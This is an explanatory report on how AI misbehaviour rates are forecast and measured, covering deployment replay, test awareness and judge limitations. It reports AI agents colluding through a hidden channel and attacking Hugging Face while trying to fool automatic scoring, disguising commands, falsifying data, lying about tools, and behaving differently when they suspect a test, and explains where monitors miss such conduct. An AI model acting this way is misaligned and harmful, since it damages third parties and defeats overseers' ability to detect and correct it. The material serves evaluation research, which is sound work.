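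OpenAI could learn more by replaying one fixed set of conversations through the live system every week. Comparing the rate on that set with the rate in real use would show whether the system or its users had changed, because a change in the system would move both rates, while a change in the users would move only the rate in real use. Williams and colleagues conclude that, for forecasting, it may be better to replay only the most recent conversations than to sample from the whole of the previous deployment, as they did.

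### Public conversations instead of private ones

People outside OpenAI cannot replay its users' conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat, a public dataset, as a substitute. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish what they typed. They had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 conversations, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in real use.

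The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues reported an average error of a factor of 2.44 using WildChat and 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, slightly better than guessing. The WildChat prompts also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, even though people had written them more than a year before that model existed.

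Predictions were much worse for agentic behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll chose six kinds of misbehaviour that seemed most connected to tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. The errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. This is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The real rates also came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is much rarer than in Codex, so predictions from WildChat might be even worse for coding agents.

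Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the judge, the average error on misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer doesn't show the doubts in the reasoning behind it.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a judge found anything wrong with their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. They are unsure why. Ordinary conversations may reveal a behavioural tendency that also appears in dangerous situations, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary failures, in which case the correlation is little evidence about dangerous ones.

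### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Suppose the model recognises (or wrongly suspects) a test in a share r of trials. If its misbehaviour rate is a in those trials and b in the others, the overall rate is

ra + (1 − r)b.

Tests and real use can then have different rates even if a and b never change, because r differs.

Williams and colleagues estimated how easily GPT-5.2 could distinguish tests from real use by having a separate copy of the model classify its transcripts. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated deployment transcripts. Many of the real conversations it misclassified involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork, which look like tests.

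Suppose a model misbehaves 0.1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 1% of the time when it doesn't. If it took 99% of runs in a traditional test and 5.4% of real conversations to be tests, it would misbehave in about 0.11% of the test runs and 0.95% of the real conversations, so the test would understate the real rate almost ninefold. The 99% and 5.4% figures are probably too high for most purposes, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly mentioned being in an alignment test in between 1.2% and 26.8% of runs on two groups of such tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

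Even replayed tasks can look artificial to agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. The judge found serious misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the models were equally prone to it, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

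OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed this awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so awareness that the models put into words does not explain the difference. This comparison can't rule out that a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found such awareness in 41% of Astra's runs at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra showed so much awareness and there was so little time for testing.

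Recognising a test can also raise the rate. UK AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges and found that it attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled out such access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly noticed flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the 12% rate would overstate how often it would attack outside a test. UK AISI does not yet know how much Astra's beliefs about the simulation affected the rate. It also notes that in earlier real incidents, models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting out of bounds.

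### Agents that were not isolated

The tests described so far count each run as a separate trial. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. It intended each agent to work alone. METR, an independent evaluator, later studied the records with OpenAI's cooperation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

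Of the 1,200 communicating agents, 700 (58%) joined the attack. This rate does not estimate how likely an agent is to attack a company when it works alone, because these agents shared discoveries and gave each other tasks. In nine of 30 of their runs that METR sampled at random, the agent had received assignments that traced back to one particular agent. Many agents also had the same motive, because they faced impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scoring.

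Such dependence makes the usual error bars almost meaningless. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up a channel, and 700 agents join an attack whenever there is a channel. About 37% of such experiments would have no attackers and the rest would have 700. Someone who saw 700 attackers and treated the agents as independent would report a rate of 7%, give or take half a percentage point. But the whole experiment is only one trial of this kind of behaviour, and the next experiment might well have no attackers.

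Deployment simulation would not have measured the probability of such an event, because it replays one conversation or task at a time. A test of separate agents can still measure how often each looks for others, as long as the agents stay isolated. OpenAI later examined a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on similar tasks and found that 43% included some speculation about other agents and whether they could be contacted. The figure for GPT-6 Astra was under 4%. Measuring how often such searches would lead to a joint attack would require repeating the experiment with whole groups of agents.

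### What filtered records and automated judges leave out

Williams and colleagues calculated the observed rates only from ChatGPT conversations with people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, large business customers, software that calls the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file. People who choose a temporary chat may well ask about more sensitive things. Removing personal details from the conversations can also change the trial. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggests that this step may cause the judge to wrongly flag facts as fabricated, and may do so more for one model than another.

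Each simulated trial also stops after one turn by the new model, so it doesn't show how the user and the model would have reacted to each other afterwards. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Rare failures are a harder limit, as OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

The correlation of 0.91 is between forecasts and observed rates that both come from the same judge's verdicts, so the judge's errors are easy to overlook. If the judge misses half of all lies about tools in both, the forecast and the observed rate can agree perfectly at half the true rate.

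OpenAI tested the judge it uses for coding agents on 21 real transcripts that people had labelled as serious misbehaviour. The judge rated them serious 97.6% of the time, and it rated 63 borderline transcripts serious 69% of the time. OpenAI then imitated unknown kinds of misbehaviour by deleting the description of each kind from the judge's instructions. Without the descriptions, the judge rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious, although it gave 95% of them at least the next rating down. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts with a serious rating, so they could miss many cases of a new kind.

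A transcript may also be a poor record of what happened. In the July incident, METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale.

Judges of misalignment rely heavily on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Comparing Astra's 34 serious flags with GPT-5.6 Sol's 73 may therefore overstate the improvement. If, hypothetically, the judge caught 90% of Sol's serious actions but only 50% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 81 and 68, and most of the improvement would disappear. A judge can still recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing any reasoning, but it is much harder to tell from actions alone whether a model has done badly at a task on purpose.
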